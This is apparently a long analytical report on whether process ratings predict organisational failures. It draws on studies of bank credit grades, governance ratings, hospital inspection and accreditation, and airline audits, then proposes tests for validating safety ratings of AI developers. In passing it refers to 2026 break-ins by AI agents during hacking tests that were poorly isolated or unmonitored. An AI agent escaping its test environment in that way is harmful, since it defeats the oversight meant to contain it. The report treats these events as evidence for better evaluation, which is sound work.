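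The classifier is correct 898 times out of 1,000. A rule that never flags anyone is correct 980 times. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, put this problem to psychologists who were using test scores to classify patients. They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The same classifier can pass or fail that standard depending on where somebody uses it:

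| Base rate | Share of flagged that fail | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 14% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% | 88% | 80% |

The classifier is more accurate than a rule that never flags anyone only when the base rate of failure is above about 11%. When failures are rarer than that, never flagging anyone is more accurate, so the classifier's accuracy is not a reason to use it.

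Accuracy is a harsh standard here, though, because it counts a missed catastrophe and an unnecessary inspection as equal mistakes. It is still useful to know that a flagged developer has a 14% risk and a cleared one has a risk below 0.5%.

### Precision, recall and the Brier score

Precision and recall describe the flags better. Precision is the share of flagged cases that fail, 14% here. Recall is the share of failures that the classifier flags, 80% here. Flagging everyone gives perfect recall but only 2% precision. If the classifier flags no one, recall is zero and precision is undefined because there are no flags to count. Both measures are crude when there are few failures. After two failures, measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a classifier with a true recall of 80% would catch both only 64% of the time.

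Precision and recall also need a cut-off. The Brier score judges the probabilities directly. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a non-failure as 0, so lower is better. For the 1,000 company-years above:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 14% for flagged company-years, 0.45% for the rest | 0.0177 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.0196 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.0200 |
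| 100% for flagged company-years, 0% for the rest | 0.1020 |

The bottom two rows show that treating every flag from a good classifier as a certainty scores five times worse than using only the base rate. But denying that there is any risk scores almost as well as stating the risk correctly.

On a short record the denier can win. After 27 clean company-years, a forecast of 0% has a perfect score and an honest 2% doesn't. If one of the 27 had ended in failure, the scores would be 0.0370 for the denier and 0.0360 for the 2% forecast. (A logarithmic score would separate them, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put the chance of something that happened at zero.)

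### Unequal costs

The right cut-off depends on what happens after a developer is flagged. Suppose a failure costs $100 million, an inspection costs $1 million, and inspecting a developer halves its risk of failure. If that risk is *p* before the inspection, inspecting saves *p* × $50 million on average, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 2%. Inspecting a flagged developer, whose risk is 14%, saves $7 million on average. Inspecting a cleared one saves only about $225,000, so it isn't worth the cost. The classifier is therefore useful even though 86% of its flags are false alarms.

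Suppose instead that a flag means a year's ban on new releases, which also halves the risk but costs the developer $1 billion. The expected saving of $7 million is far less than that cost, so the same probability that justifies an inspection doesn't justify a ban.

If a failure costs $10 billion, an inspection is worth its cost at any risk above 0.02%, so the regulator should inspect every developer and the classifier makes no difference to the decision. This may be the realistic case for the worst harms that people fear from AI. A rating is most useful to a regulator when failures are bad enough to be worth preventing but not so bad that every developer is worth inspecting.

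### The Qualitative Bankruptcy dataset

The public Qualitative Bankruptcy dataset closely resembles a set of process ratings with known outcomes. Experts rated 250 companies positive, average or negative on industry risk, management risk, financial flexibility, credibility, competitiveness and operating risk, and the dataset records whether each company went bankrupt. Classifiers predict bankruptcy very accurately from these ratings. The record published with the file, *qualitative-bankruptcy* (Martin, Uthayakumar and colleagues, 2014), lists an error rate of 2% for a rule that uses only one of the six factors.

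Dehouche (2020), in *On Evaluating the Quality of Rule-Based Classification Systems*, found a rule that makes no errors on the dataset. It predicts bankruptcy if a company's competitiveness is negative, or if its competitiveness is average and its financial flexibility and credibility are both negative. Otherwise, it predicts survival. Dehouche calls the dataset trivial and regrets that researchers still use it as a benchmark.

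Taken at face value, these results suggest that six rough expert judgments are enough to predict nearly every failure, which would be very good news for the field. Whether the results can be read that way depends on where the sample of companies came from and when the experts rated them.

According to the file's record, Martin and colleagues, at two institutions in India, collected the data on the 250 companies themselves, using six factors from Kim and Han's 2003 study of experts' bankruptcy judgments. Researchers often credit the data to Kim and Han instead, as Dehouche does. Dehouche reports that experts in the 2003 study rated 772 companies and that the best of three methods classified 94.0% of 232 cases correctly. Because the newer file covers different companies, those results aren't evidence that it is reliable. The newer companies also seem to have been easier to classify, since three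 factors were enough for a perfect score.

The file has 107 companies with one outcome and 143 with the other, so at least 43% went bankrupt. No ordinary population of businesses fails at that rate, so somebody must have picked bankrupt companies on purpose. De Andrés, Lorca and colleagues (2011) criticize earlier bankruptcy research for matching each bankrupt company with a known survivor and then measuring accuracy on the result, which they call a major fallacy. King and Zeng's formula could correct the intercept for the oversampling, but only if the companies within each outcome were selected at random. If the collectors preferred clear examples of healthy and dying companies, the coefficients are wrong too, and no formula can correct them.

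The record also doesn't include the dates of the ratings or the bankruptcies, or whether the experts knew the outcomes. Anyone who knows that a company collapsed will find it hard to rate its competitiveness "positive". Hindsight can easily bias a judgment as broad as competitiveness, which covers market position, core capacities and strategy, and Dehouche's rule relies on this factor most.

Even ratings made before a bankruptcy could partly reflect the failure they are meant to predict. According to Data Science Dojo's *Predict Bankruptcy from Qualitative parameters from experts*, credibility includes a company's credit history and its relations with financial institutions. A company about to go bankrupt has often missed payments already, so an expert who marks its credibility as negative may be reporting a failure that has already begun.

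This evidence doesn't prove that the experts knew the outcomes, but that would explain the one-factor rule's accuracy more simply than good judgment would. Expert judgments are ordinarily noisy, which limits how well they can predict anything. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.65, roughly the level of agreement among the legal experts who judged compliance with the AI Act, a single expert's rating can't correlate with any outcome above √0.65, or about 0.81. The one-factor rule agrees with the outcomes at a kappa of 0.97. Averaging several experts' ratings could raise the limit to about that level, but bankruptcy would also have to depend on almost nothing except what the experts were rating, with no room for luck.

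The same thing could happen with AI developers. If a researcher in 2028 asked experts to rate how each company had managed risk in 2026, the companies that had failed in between would get poor marks, and a classifier using those ratings would appear to predict the failures very well.

The file is also a poor source of estimates to borrow for AI. A rule that is right about 98% of bankrupt companies and 98% of survivors implies an odds ratio of 49 × 49, or about 2,400, for one judgment on a three-point scale. A hierarchical model would carry that figure into its estimates for AI. Even if the figure were genuine, in an industry where 2% of companies fail each year, half of the companies the rule flagged would survive the year.

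## Whether process ratings have predicted failures in other industries

The bankruptcy file can't show whether expert judgments predict failure, because it doesn't record when the experts made them. Researchers in banking, corporate governance and health care have run better tests, using ratings with known dates. Forward tests, which compare one year's ratings with later failures, are the most useful. Studies that measure both at about the same time are weaker, because a low rating may be a result of the failure rather than an early sign of it.

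### Bankers' judgments of management

*The Role of Non-financial Factors in Internal Credit Ratings* (Grunert, Norden and Weber, 2002) uses 409 yearly ratings of 160 medium-sized companies from the files of four German banks. Each bank gave a company a financial rating, based on factors such as debt and profits, a non-financial rating, based on factors such as management quality and market position, and an overall rating that combined the two. The paper puts all the ratings on a scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (very much in danger of default) and checks which companies defaulted in the following year.

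| Overall grade | Company-years | Defaults in the next year | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 62 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 131 | 11 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 124 | 25 | 20.2% |
| 5 | 56 | 20 | 35.7% |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |

The default rate rises with each worse grade, which supports the ranking. Pluto and Tasche, by contrast, had to assume that a bank had ranked its borrowers correctly.

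Grunert and colleagues tested what the non-financial judgments added by fitting one model with the financial rating and another with the overall rating. At a 50% cut-off, the financial rating correctly predicted 39 of the 69 defaults, with 19 false alarms. The overall rating correctly predicted 41, with six false alarms. Its Brier score was 0.071, compared with 0.086 for the financial rating (lower is better). The non-financial rating alone did about as well as the financial one, with a score of 0.082.

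That is good evidence for qualitative judgment, but a simpler comparison shows no benefit. The rank correlation with later defaults was 0.38 for the financial rating and 0.37 for the overall rating. The models also accounted for which bank made the loan, and one bank had 52 of the 69 defaults. If the banks used the scale differently, their judgments may have helped distinguish between borrowers at the same bank without improving the ranking of all 160 companies.

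In another test, the researchers replaced the banks' financial ratings with ten financial measures, such as cash flow and equity, for 278 company-years with enough data. A model using these measures predicted 13 of 42 defaults. Adding the banks' judgments of management quality and market position raised that to 21, and both models gave five false alarms. Management quality was statistically significant, but market position wasn't among the significant predictors the researchers reported.

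Grunert and colleagues also fitted their models to a random half of the borrowers and tested them on the other half. They did this 100 times, and the overall rating had the better Brier score 99 times. This is reassuring, although both halves came from the same banks and years.

The main confounder is that banks had some control over the outcome. A default could mean that the bank had withdrawn credit or set money aside for an expected loss. A banker who distrusted a company's managers might give the company a bad grade and then take one of these steps, making the grade look like a good prediction. The sample also deliberately included extra companies in distress, so the default rates in the table don't apply to ordinary borrowers.

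The researchers repeated the analysis for defaults in the same year as the rating. The financial rating missed 30 of 40 defaults, while the overall rating missed only 15. For defaults in the following year, the financial rating missed 30 and the overall rating missed 28. The files don't record whether a same-year default came before the rating, so some bankers may have marked a company down after it defaulted. Someone with only the same-year results could easily have overestimated how much the judgments help predict defaults.

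Newer studies support using non-financial information to predict company failures, but not necessarily using judgments about management. Cheraghali, in *The value of non-financial information for default prediction*, used about 1.2 million company-years from Norway and found that adding facts about the chief executive and the company improved predictions. A chief executive's characteristics are recorded in a register, so using them doesn't require anyone to judge whether the executive is good at the job. *The role of financial, macroeconomic and non-financial information* found a similar benefit for small and medium-sized companies in Portugal, including in data that the researchers hadn't used to fit the model.

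### Governance ratings after Enron

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, several firms sold ratings of how well companies were run. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), claimed that its ratings could have helped investors avoid losses from those scandals. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested four such ratings. It checked whether American companies' scores at the end of 2005 predicted accounting restatements (corrections to published accounts) and shareholder lawsuits over the next two years.

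This table shows how the odds of failure changed when a company's score was one standard deviation better, after adjusting for differences such as company size. A figure below 1 means companies with better scores had fewer failures.

| Rating | Companies rated | Main evidence | Odds of a restatement | Odds of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | 6,714 | Financial statements | 0.73 | 0.67 |
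| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | 1,565 | Hundreds of yes-or-no items on governance | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| ISS | 5,059 | 64 items from filings and company surveys | 0.92 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |
| The Corporate Library | 1,906 | Analysts' judgment, given as a grade from A to F | 0.96 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) |

Two of the four ratings predicted both kinds of failure, but this did little to help pick out individual companies. Of 1,489 companies with a GMI rating and the other necessary data, 108 restated their accounts. A model without the rating flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. Adding the rating raised the number caught to 28, mostly because the model flagged more companies, 240 in all. The share of flagged companies that restated rose only from 11.2% to 11.7%.

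Before the researchers adjusted for company size, share trading and the behaviour of the share price, an ISS score one standard deviation better was associated with 46% higher odds of a lawsuit. The difference vanished after the adjustments. Differences in exposure could have affected the AI break-ins of 2026 in a similar way.

Audit Integrity's success isn't evidence that a rating can forecast new misconduct. The restatements could concern accounts from as early as 2004, so a bad score at the end of 2005 may have detected an existing error rather than predicted a new one. That would still be useful to an investor, who loses money when the error comes out. Daines and colleagues also point out that a company has to detect a misstatement before it can correct it, so restatements are subject to detection bias.

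The researchers also found that an Audit Integrity score one standard deviation better was associated with a return on assets 2.6 percentage points higher in the following period. When they controlled for the previous year's return, the difference fell to 0.5 points. Profitable companies tend to stay profitable, so a rating can seem to predict future profits by reflecting current ones. But if good governance had also raised the earlier profits, this adjustment would hide part of its benefit.

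Audit Integrity's rating could have helped a buyer avoid some bad companies, but it would have been much less help in choosing between good ones. Shares in the worst-rated tenth of companies later returned 0.86 percentage points a month less than the researchers' model of normal returns predicted. The best-rated tenth did only slightly better than the middle.

ISS had plenty of past results. It said it had run over 4,000 statistical tests linking governance to risk and performance, and had weighted its 64 items by how well they matched past outcomes. But Daines and colleagues found that its rating had almost no ability to predict later outcomes. They suggest raters may have overfitted their models to past results.

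*Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), the final version of the study, concluded that commercial governance rankings don't provide useful information for shareholders. In February 2010, RiskMetrics, which had bought ISS, announced that it would drop the score, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010). RiskMetrics moved to separate ratings in four categories and stopped giving companies extra credit when their directors took ISS courses.

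ESG ratings have done somewhat better when tested against later events. *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) found that the consensus of several raters predicted later ESG news about a company, but less well when the raters disagreed. News is an imperfect measure of outcomes because coverage is uneven.

### Monitoring scores for English hospitals

In 2013 England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) introduced a tool called Intelligent Monitoring to help it decide which hospitals to inspect first. The tool combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, staff surveys, whistleblowers' reports and staff flu vaccinations. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The tool added up these scores and divided the sum by the highest possible total.

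*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections of NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Large teams of specialists carried out the inspections, on average 77 days after the latest score. If the tool worked, the inspectors should have found more problems at trusts with high risk scores.

| Risk group | Rated outstanding or good | Rated as requiring improvement or inadequate | Share with a poor rating |
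|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The low-risk trusts did slightly worse than the high-risk ones. The tool's prediction was right for 49 of the 103 inspections, or 47.6%. Predicting a poor result every time would have been right for 82 of them, or 80%. Using the exact scores instead of two groups gave no better results. A poorly performing trust had a 54% chance of having a higher risk score than a well-performing one, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

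The tool did somewhat better at finding the very worst trusts. Inspectors found 6 of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). A regulator that could inspect only 27 trusts would have found six inadequate ones by inspecting that band, instead of the three or four expected from choosing at random, but would still have missed more than half of the inadequate trusts. With so few cases, the difference between the two groups could well be chance (*p* = 0.08).

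Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the tool may have been too simple. It gave every indicator equal weight, so dozens of irrelevant measures could obscure a useful warning. Equal weights had worked for Dawes, but with far fewer inputs. A more complicated tool would not necessarily work better. According to *Wisdom of patients*, an earlier CQC tool combined hundreds of weighted indicators with comments that staff had coded by hand, and it drew heavy criticism for its complexity and the quality of its information.

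The outcome in this study was also a rating, so a good monitoring tool could have failed the test if the inspectors were unreliable or looked at things the indicators didn't cover. The CQC might also have used other information to bring forward some inspections and delay others. The study shows that the tool couldn't predict what inspectors would find, which it was designed to do, but not that it was unrelated to patient harm.

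### Accreditation and patient deaths

Researchers can test hospital accreditation more directly, because they can count deaths. In the United States, most hospitals pay a private organisation to inspect and accredit them, while others rely on inspections by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or older at 4,400 hospitals.

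| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

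These figures are adjusted for differences in patients and hospitals. The researchers concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, because the difference for medical patients (*p* = 0.03) did not meet the strict significance threshold they had set to account for testing several outcomes. But a difference of 0.4 percentage points is four deaths per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval: one to eight), which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it.

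The main results don't test whether accreditation predicts later outcomes, because the admissions were in 2014 and the inspections took place between 2014 and 2017. Both groups also had inspectors, so a study like this could find little difference simply because state inspectors were about as good as private ones.

The accredited and state-inspected hospitals also differed greatly in size. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, but there were few large state-inspected hospitals to compare with the large accredited ones, so the adjustment could only partly correct for the difference. Pellegrini adds that researchers should study the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve, which is reasonable as long as they name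 those outcomes before seeing the results.

Other studies are more favourable on the whole. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, includes 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found none, and none found harm overall. Some compared hospitals by how fully they met the standards, which is closer to grading them than to passing or failing them. In several of these, hospitals that complied more fully had lower death rates, but those studies covered only one American and one Danish scheme, and others found no difference.

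Later work hasn't settled the question. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart-attack patients were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days at accredited hospitals, but it found no benefit for readmissions or length of stay. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time, which better accounts for lasting differences between them, and found no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have begun receiving sicker patients, but they doubt that this fully explains the results.

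Another approach is to compare each hospital with itself, so that differences between good and bad hospitals can't explain the result. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared deaths at nearly 2,000 hospitals in the weeks before, during and after a surprise inspection. Deaths within 30 days of admission were 1.5% lower, in relative terms, for patients admitted during the inspections, and 5.9% lower at major teaching hospitals, according to HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections*.

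The result suggests that how staff work affects whether patients survive. It also means inspectors may not see how staff normally work. An AI developer could also work differently while an auditor is in the building, which is a reason to want records from months when no auditor was there.

### Safety culture at work

Researchers in industrial safety often ask employees whether their employer takes safety seriously, and they call a work group's shared view on this the group's safety climate. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies and found that a group's safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than the other factors examined.

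This is encouraging for raters who use staff surveys, but the timing of the surveys matters. Someone who saw a colleague lose a finger last month will probably give the employer a worse score, so the injury may explain the survey result rather than the other way round. A meta-analysis can't remove this problem if its studies counted accidents that happened before the survey or at about the same time.

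Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied American nuclear plants in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*. Plants where staff reported a better safety culture also tended to have better safety performance at the time, but the evidence for a link with later performance was more tentative. Because the researchers had no meltdowns to count, they had to measure less serious safety problems, much as an AI rater might have to use precursors to failures.

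Both studies collected answers from the people who do the work, which FLI and SaferAI don't do systematically. FLI sends its survey to the company, and a company's answer about its whistleblowing policy is quite different from a hundred engineers' answers about whether they would dare to use it.

### Airlines that choose an audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade body, runs a safety audit called IOSA. Airlines must pass it to belong to IATA, but they don't have to join. IATA publishes accident rates for airlines that have passed and for those that haven't, and the rates have generally been lower for those that passed. This may be partly because safer airlines are more willing to volunteer.

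Suppose there are 100 airlines of equal size. Half are careful and have one accident per million flights, and half are careless and have three. An audit has no effect on safety, but 40 of the careful airlines pass it and only 10 of the careless ones do. The airlines that pass will have (40 × 1 + 10 × 3)/50 = 1.4 accidents per million flights, and the others will have (10 × 1 + 40 × 3)/50 = 2.6. The audit appears to cut the accident rate by almost half, although it doesn't prevent any accidents.

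This self-selection makes it hard to tell whether audits improve airline safety. It matters less to a passenger choosing between two airlines, because the audited one is still likely to be safer. A rating can therefore predict failures well even if the practices it measures don't prevent them.

An audit certificate may stop predicting failures when the audit becomes compulsory. If all 100 airlines had to take the same audit and all passed, the certificate wouldn't distinguish careful airlines from careless ones. An AI developer that volunteers for an audit today may reveal something about itself by volunteering. Once Illinois requires audits in 2028, large developers there won't have that choice, so only the auditors' findings can distinguish them.

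The developers that answered FLI's survey might likewise turn out to be safer than those that didn't, but that wouldn't show that answering surveys, or adopting the practices in them, reduces risk. To separate a scheme's effect from existing differences between organisations that join and those that don't, researchers can follow the same organisation before and after it joins, as in the Mexican study, or assign audits at random, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat.

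### Features of the better predictors

Four features could plausibly help a rating predict failures: many past failures to learn from, direct access to the organisation, feedback when the rater is wrong, and indicators close to the cause of harm. The entries below compare the ratings with forward tests to the two main AI ratings on these features. Some entries are judgment calls.

| Rating | Many failures | Direct access | Feedback | Close to the cause | Predicted later failures |
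|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German banks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit Integrity | Yes | No | Some | Yes, for restatements | Modestly |
| GMI | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | Modestly |
| ISS | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly not | Hardly at all |
| The Corporate Library | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | Hardly at all |
| CQC monitoring | Yes | Partly | Little | Partly | Hardly at all |
| FLI | No | Little | Not from failures | Partly | Unknown |
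| SaferAI | No | No | Not from failures | Mostly not | Unknown |

A rater can check its ratings against outcomes when there have been many failures, but that doesn't guarantee the ratings will be predictive. ISS had thousands of companies to learn from, and its score still predicted almost nothing. There have been too few serious AI failures for FLI and SaferAI to check their ratings this way.

Direct access probably helps banks, which can question a borrower's managers and see accounts that the public can't. But Audit Integrity did fairly well without it, and accreditation doesn't clearly separate safe hospitals from dangerous ones, even though accreditors visit them. Among the AI ratings, FLI's only direct access is its survey, and SaferAI has none.

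Banks also get unusually good feedback, because they usually grade borrowers every year and lose money when the grades are wrong. ISS got feedback from its own tests on past data, but nobody seems to have forced it to compare its forecasts with later events before outside researchers made that comparison. FLI and SaferAI hear from critics and from the companies they grade. They can use this feedback to correct a misread policy, but not to learn whether the policy prevents accidents.

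The evidence is strongest for indicators close to the cause of harm. Audit Integrity's rating, which looked for signs of bad accounting, predicted restatements. The Corporate Library's overall grade did not, but its separate accounting score did, and a score one standard deviation better went with 22% lower odds of a restatement. Two results don't fit this pattern, since GMI's broad rating predicted restatements and ISS's score for audit practices did not.

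By this standard, a promise in a safety framework is only a distant indicator of accidents. For the break-ins of 2026, closer indicators would be whether a developer isolates its agents during hacking tests and whether anyone monitors them. FLI covers some things fairly close to harm, such as whether customers can remove a model's safeguards, but mixes them with indicators of transparency and governance. SaferAI's criteria also include safeguards and monitoring, but only as developers describe them.

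This evidence doesn't prove which features matter. Only six of the ratings have forward tests, and with four features to compare, a pattern could easily appear by chance. The German banks have all four, so we can't tell from their success which one was responsible. Still, FLI and SaferAI have discouragingly little of what the most successful ratings had.

### The studies compared

In this table, "forward" means that the rating came before the outcome.

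| Study | Sample and outcome | Timing | Main result | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunert and colleagues | 409 ratings of 160 German companies; 69 defaults | Forward, following year | Brier score of 0.071 with non-financial judgments, 0.086 without | Banks had some control over what counted as a default |
| Daines and colleagues | 1,565 to 6,714 US companies per rating; restatements and lawsuits | Forward, two years | Two of four ratings predicted both, modestly | Some accounting errors may have come before the rating |
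| Serafeim and Yoon | Companies with ESG ratings; later ESG news | Forward | Consensus rating predicted news, less well when raters disagreed | Uneven news coverage |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 103 inspections of English hospital trusts; inspectors' ratings | Forward, 77 days on average | 47.6% of predictions correct | Inspectors may judge different things from the indicators |
| Lam and colleagues | 4,400 US hospitals; deaths and readmissions | Mostly the same period | 30-day deaths of 10.2% against 10.6% for medical patients | State-inspected hospitals were smaller and more rural |
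| Barnett and colleagues | 1,984 US hospitals; deaths within 30 days | During inspections against the weeks around them | 1.5% relative fall in deaths | Tests the effect of being watched, not of a good rating |
| *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* | Mexican hospitals; deaths, infections and length of stay | Before and after accreditation | No significant overall improvement | Accredited hospitals may have received sicker patients |
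| Christian and colleagues | Earlier studies of workplaces; accidents and injuries | Mixed | Group safety climate had the strongest association | Accidents can change how staff answer |
| Morrow and colleagues | US nuclear plants; measures of safety performance | Same period and later | Clearer link at the time than afterwards | Recent problems can change how staff answer |

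## How to validate a rating of AI developers

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of an AI developer rating against later failures. The closest attempt that year tested a ranking of security risks. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in software built on language models, ranked using practitioners' scores for each risk. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) checks that ranking against a fixed collection of publicly reported incidents. A rater could check a developer rating in much the same way, but a ranking of risks can't show whether one developer is safer than another.

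Someone validating a developer rating could run five tests. The quick ones come first, because there is little point in waiting years for failure data on an indicator that nobody can justify.

| Test | Procedure | Pass condition | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Write down how each indicator would prevent a named type of failure | Critics accept every step, and every main cause of failure has an indicator | The rating covers practices that plausibly reduce failures |
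| Evidence | Score developers from public documents, then from audit access | Developers stay in the same order | Public documents are good enough to rank what developers actually do |
| Blind retrospective scoring | Grade old files on firms that later had accidents, mixed with files on similar firms that didn't | The accident firm gets the worse grade in at least 26 of 40 pairs | Raters can recognise bad risk management before an accident, in those industries |
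| Forward prediction | Freeze the scores and rules, then wait | Failures fall on low-ranked developers more than chance would explain | The rating ranks developers by their risk of that type of failure |
| Precursors | Compare frozen scores with lesser events | The scores predict the events, and the events can stand in for failures | The rating ranks developers by risk, without a wait for serious failures |

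### Content: a route to fewer failures

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, describes content validity as the question of whether a test's tasks cover the relevant domain. For a developer rating, this means checking that the rating explains how the practice each indicator measures would reduce failures, and that it has an indicator for every main cause of failure.

Raters don't usually publish an explanation of why a company that does well on a particular indicator should have fewer accidents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on their pledges, reviews earlier ratings and finds that they come with different theories of how the results will improve companies or public policy. Such theories explain only why publishing a grade might help.

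Dangerous-capability testing has a fairly clear route to preventing failures. A test shows that a model can, for example, write working cyberattacks. If the result crosses a threshold, the developer must add a safeguard or delay the release, and the safeguard then prevents some attacks. If any step is missing, the test prevents nothing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI told FLI that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so those tests couldn't have prevented a failure during that period. Testing can also cause failures, as it did in several of the 2026 break-ins. The indicator passes only if the rating also covers what a developer does with the results and how well it isolates the model during the test.

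Whistleblower protection works when an employee notices a danger and dares to report it, somebody competent investigates, and the company or a regulator acts. FLI's reviewers gave companies credit for the early steps, such as anonymous reporting channels, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on some of the later ones, including standards for investigations. The reviewers also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. A rating should include whistleblower protection, but it should put more weight on what happened to people who spoke up than on the text of the policy.

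Answering FLI's survey is a harder case. In its favour, the survey covers things that outsiders can't easily see, and a company answering its 35 questions may discover that nobody is responsible for one of the answers. Willingness to answer may also be a sign that a company is careful, just as volunteering for an audit may be for an airline.

However, returning a survey doesn't prevent accidents. Companies that answer already benefit from the extra evidence they give reviewers, which FLI can't verify. The survey indicator belongs in an openness score, and should be included in a safety score only if a forward test shows that companies that answer fail less often.

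The last example is endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until it is controllable and has public support. A supporter of this indicator could argue that endorsements make a ban more likely, and that a ban could prevent the worst failure. Executives who have publicly accepted the danger may also find it harder to dismiss an employee's warning. Because these companies want to build very advanced AI, signing might work against their plans, which would make a signature more informative than an ordinary promise.

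The case against using endorsements of a ban as an indicator is stronger. If endorsements did lead to a ban, it would protect everyone from every developer, so it couldn't make the developers that signed any less likely to fail than those that didn't. A company can also sign and keep building until a ban exists, while someone who runs a very careful laboratory might think a ban would push the work somewhere worse. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, yet Z.ai got an F for existential safety in July. An endorsement is evidence of a company's politics, and a rater could publish it separately, but it fails as an indicator of the company's own risk.

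These two indicators probably don't matter much to the overall ranking. They are among ten in FLI's information sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. FLI's reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 points (2 × 4/60) to that score. That is far more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but less than the 0.22-point gap between Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

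Checking in the other direction reveals gaps. For example, FLI has no indicator for how well companies protect their model weights from theft. It looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks, such as whether a model can break into a bank's systems. A developer could do one of these well and the other badly.

Benchmarks need their own content test. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a set of harmful requests within HELM Safety, which is one of FLI's indicators. The researchers ask whether the tendency to decline harmful requests is a single trait, and whether that trait alone determines how models respond. If it doesn't, two models with the same score could be safe in different ways, and a rater couldn't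 say what the score measured.

### Evidence: public files against audit files

A rating based on public documents could score the wrong thing even with excellent indicators, because developers may not follow the processes they publish and may follow others they don't publish. To measure the gap between published and actual practice, two panels score the same several developers on the same indicators, one from public documents and the other with access to internal records. The auditors with internal access need at least AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels.

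The second panel may simply be harsher. To check this, both panels can score two extra developers from the same public files. If the second panel scores them 8 points lower, the researchers can add 8 points to its other scores before calculating the gaps.

The size of the average gap matters less for a ranking than whether the gap is similar for every developer. Here are two invented results:

| Developer | Public score | Audit score, first result | Audit score, second result |
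|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 48 | 35 |
| Q | 45 | 33 | 44 |
| R | 30 | 18 | 28 |

In the first result, every developer loses 12 points, so the public scores are too high but their order is correct. In the second, the average loss is 9 points, but P loses 25 and drops behind Q. A rater who reported only the average would think the second result was better.

Confidentiality needn't prevent this test, since the auditors can publish scores without the underlying records. It would be sensible to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The bigger problem is finding developers willing to take part. A company that knows its practice falls short of its policies has good reason to refuse, so gaps between policy and practice will probably be smaller among volunteers than across the industry. The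 audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help if the law's confidentiality rules let auditors score the companies.

### Blind scoring of old accidents

Raters can test whether they would have predicted accidents in other industries, where there have been many. Suppose researchers choose 40 companies that had a serious accident, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. They match each with a company of similar size, in the same industry and country, that had no such accident in the same period. For both companies in a pair, they collect documents from at least a year before the accident. Raters then grade all 80 files in random order.

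The researchers shouldn't match companies on anything the rating is supposed to measure. If they paired companies with equally good inspection records, for example, nobody could use those records to tell the two apart, and the test would be unfairly hard.

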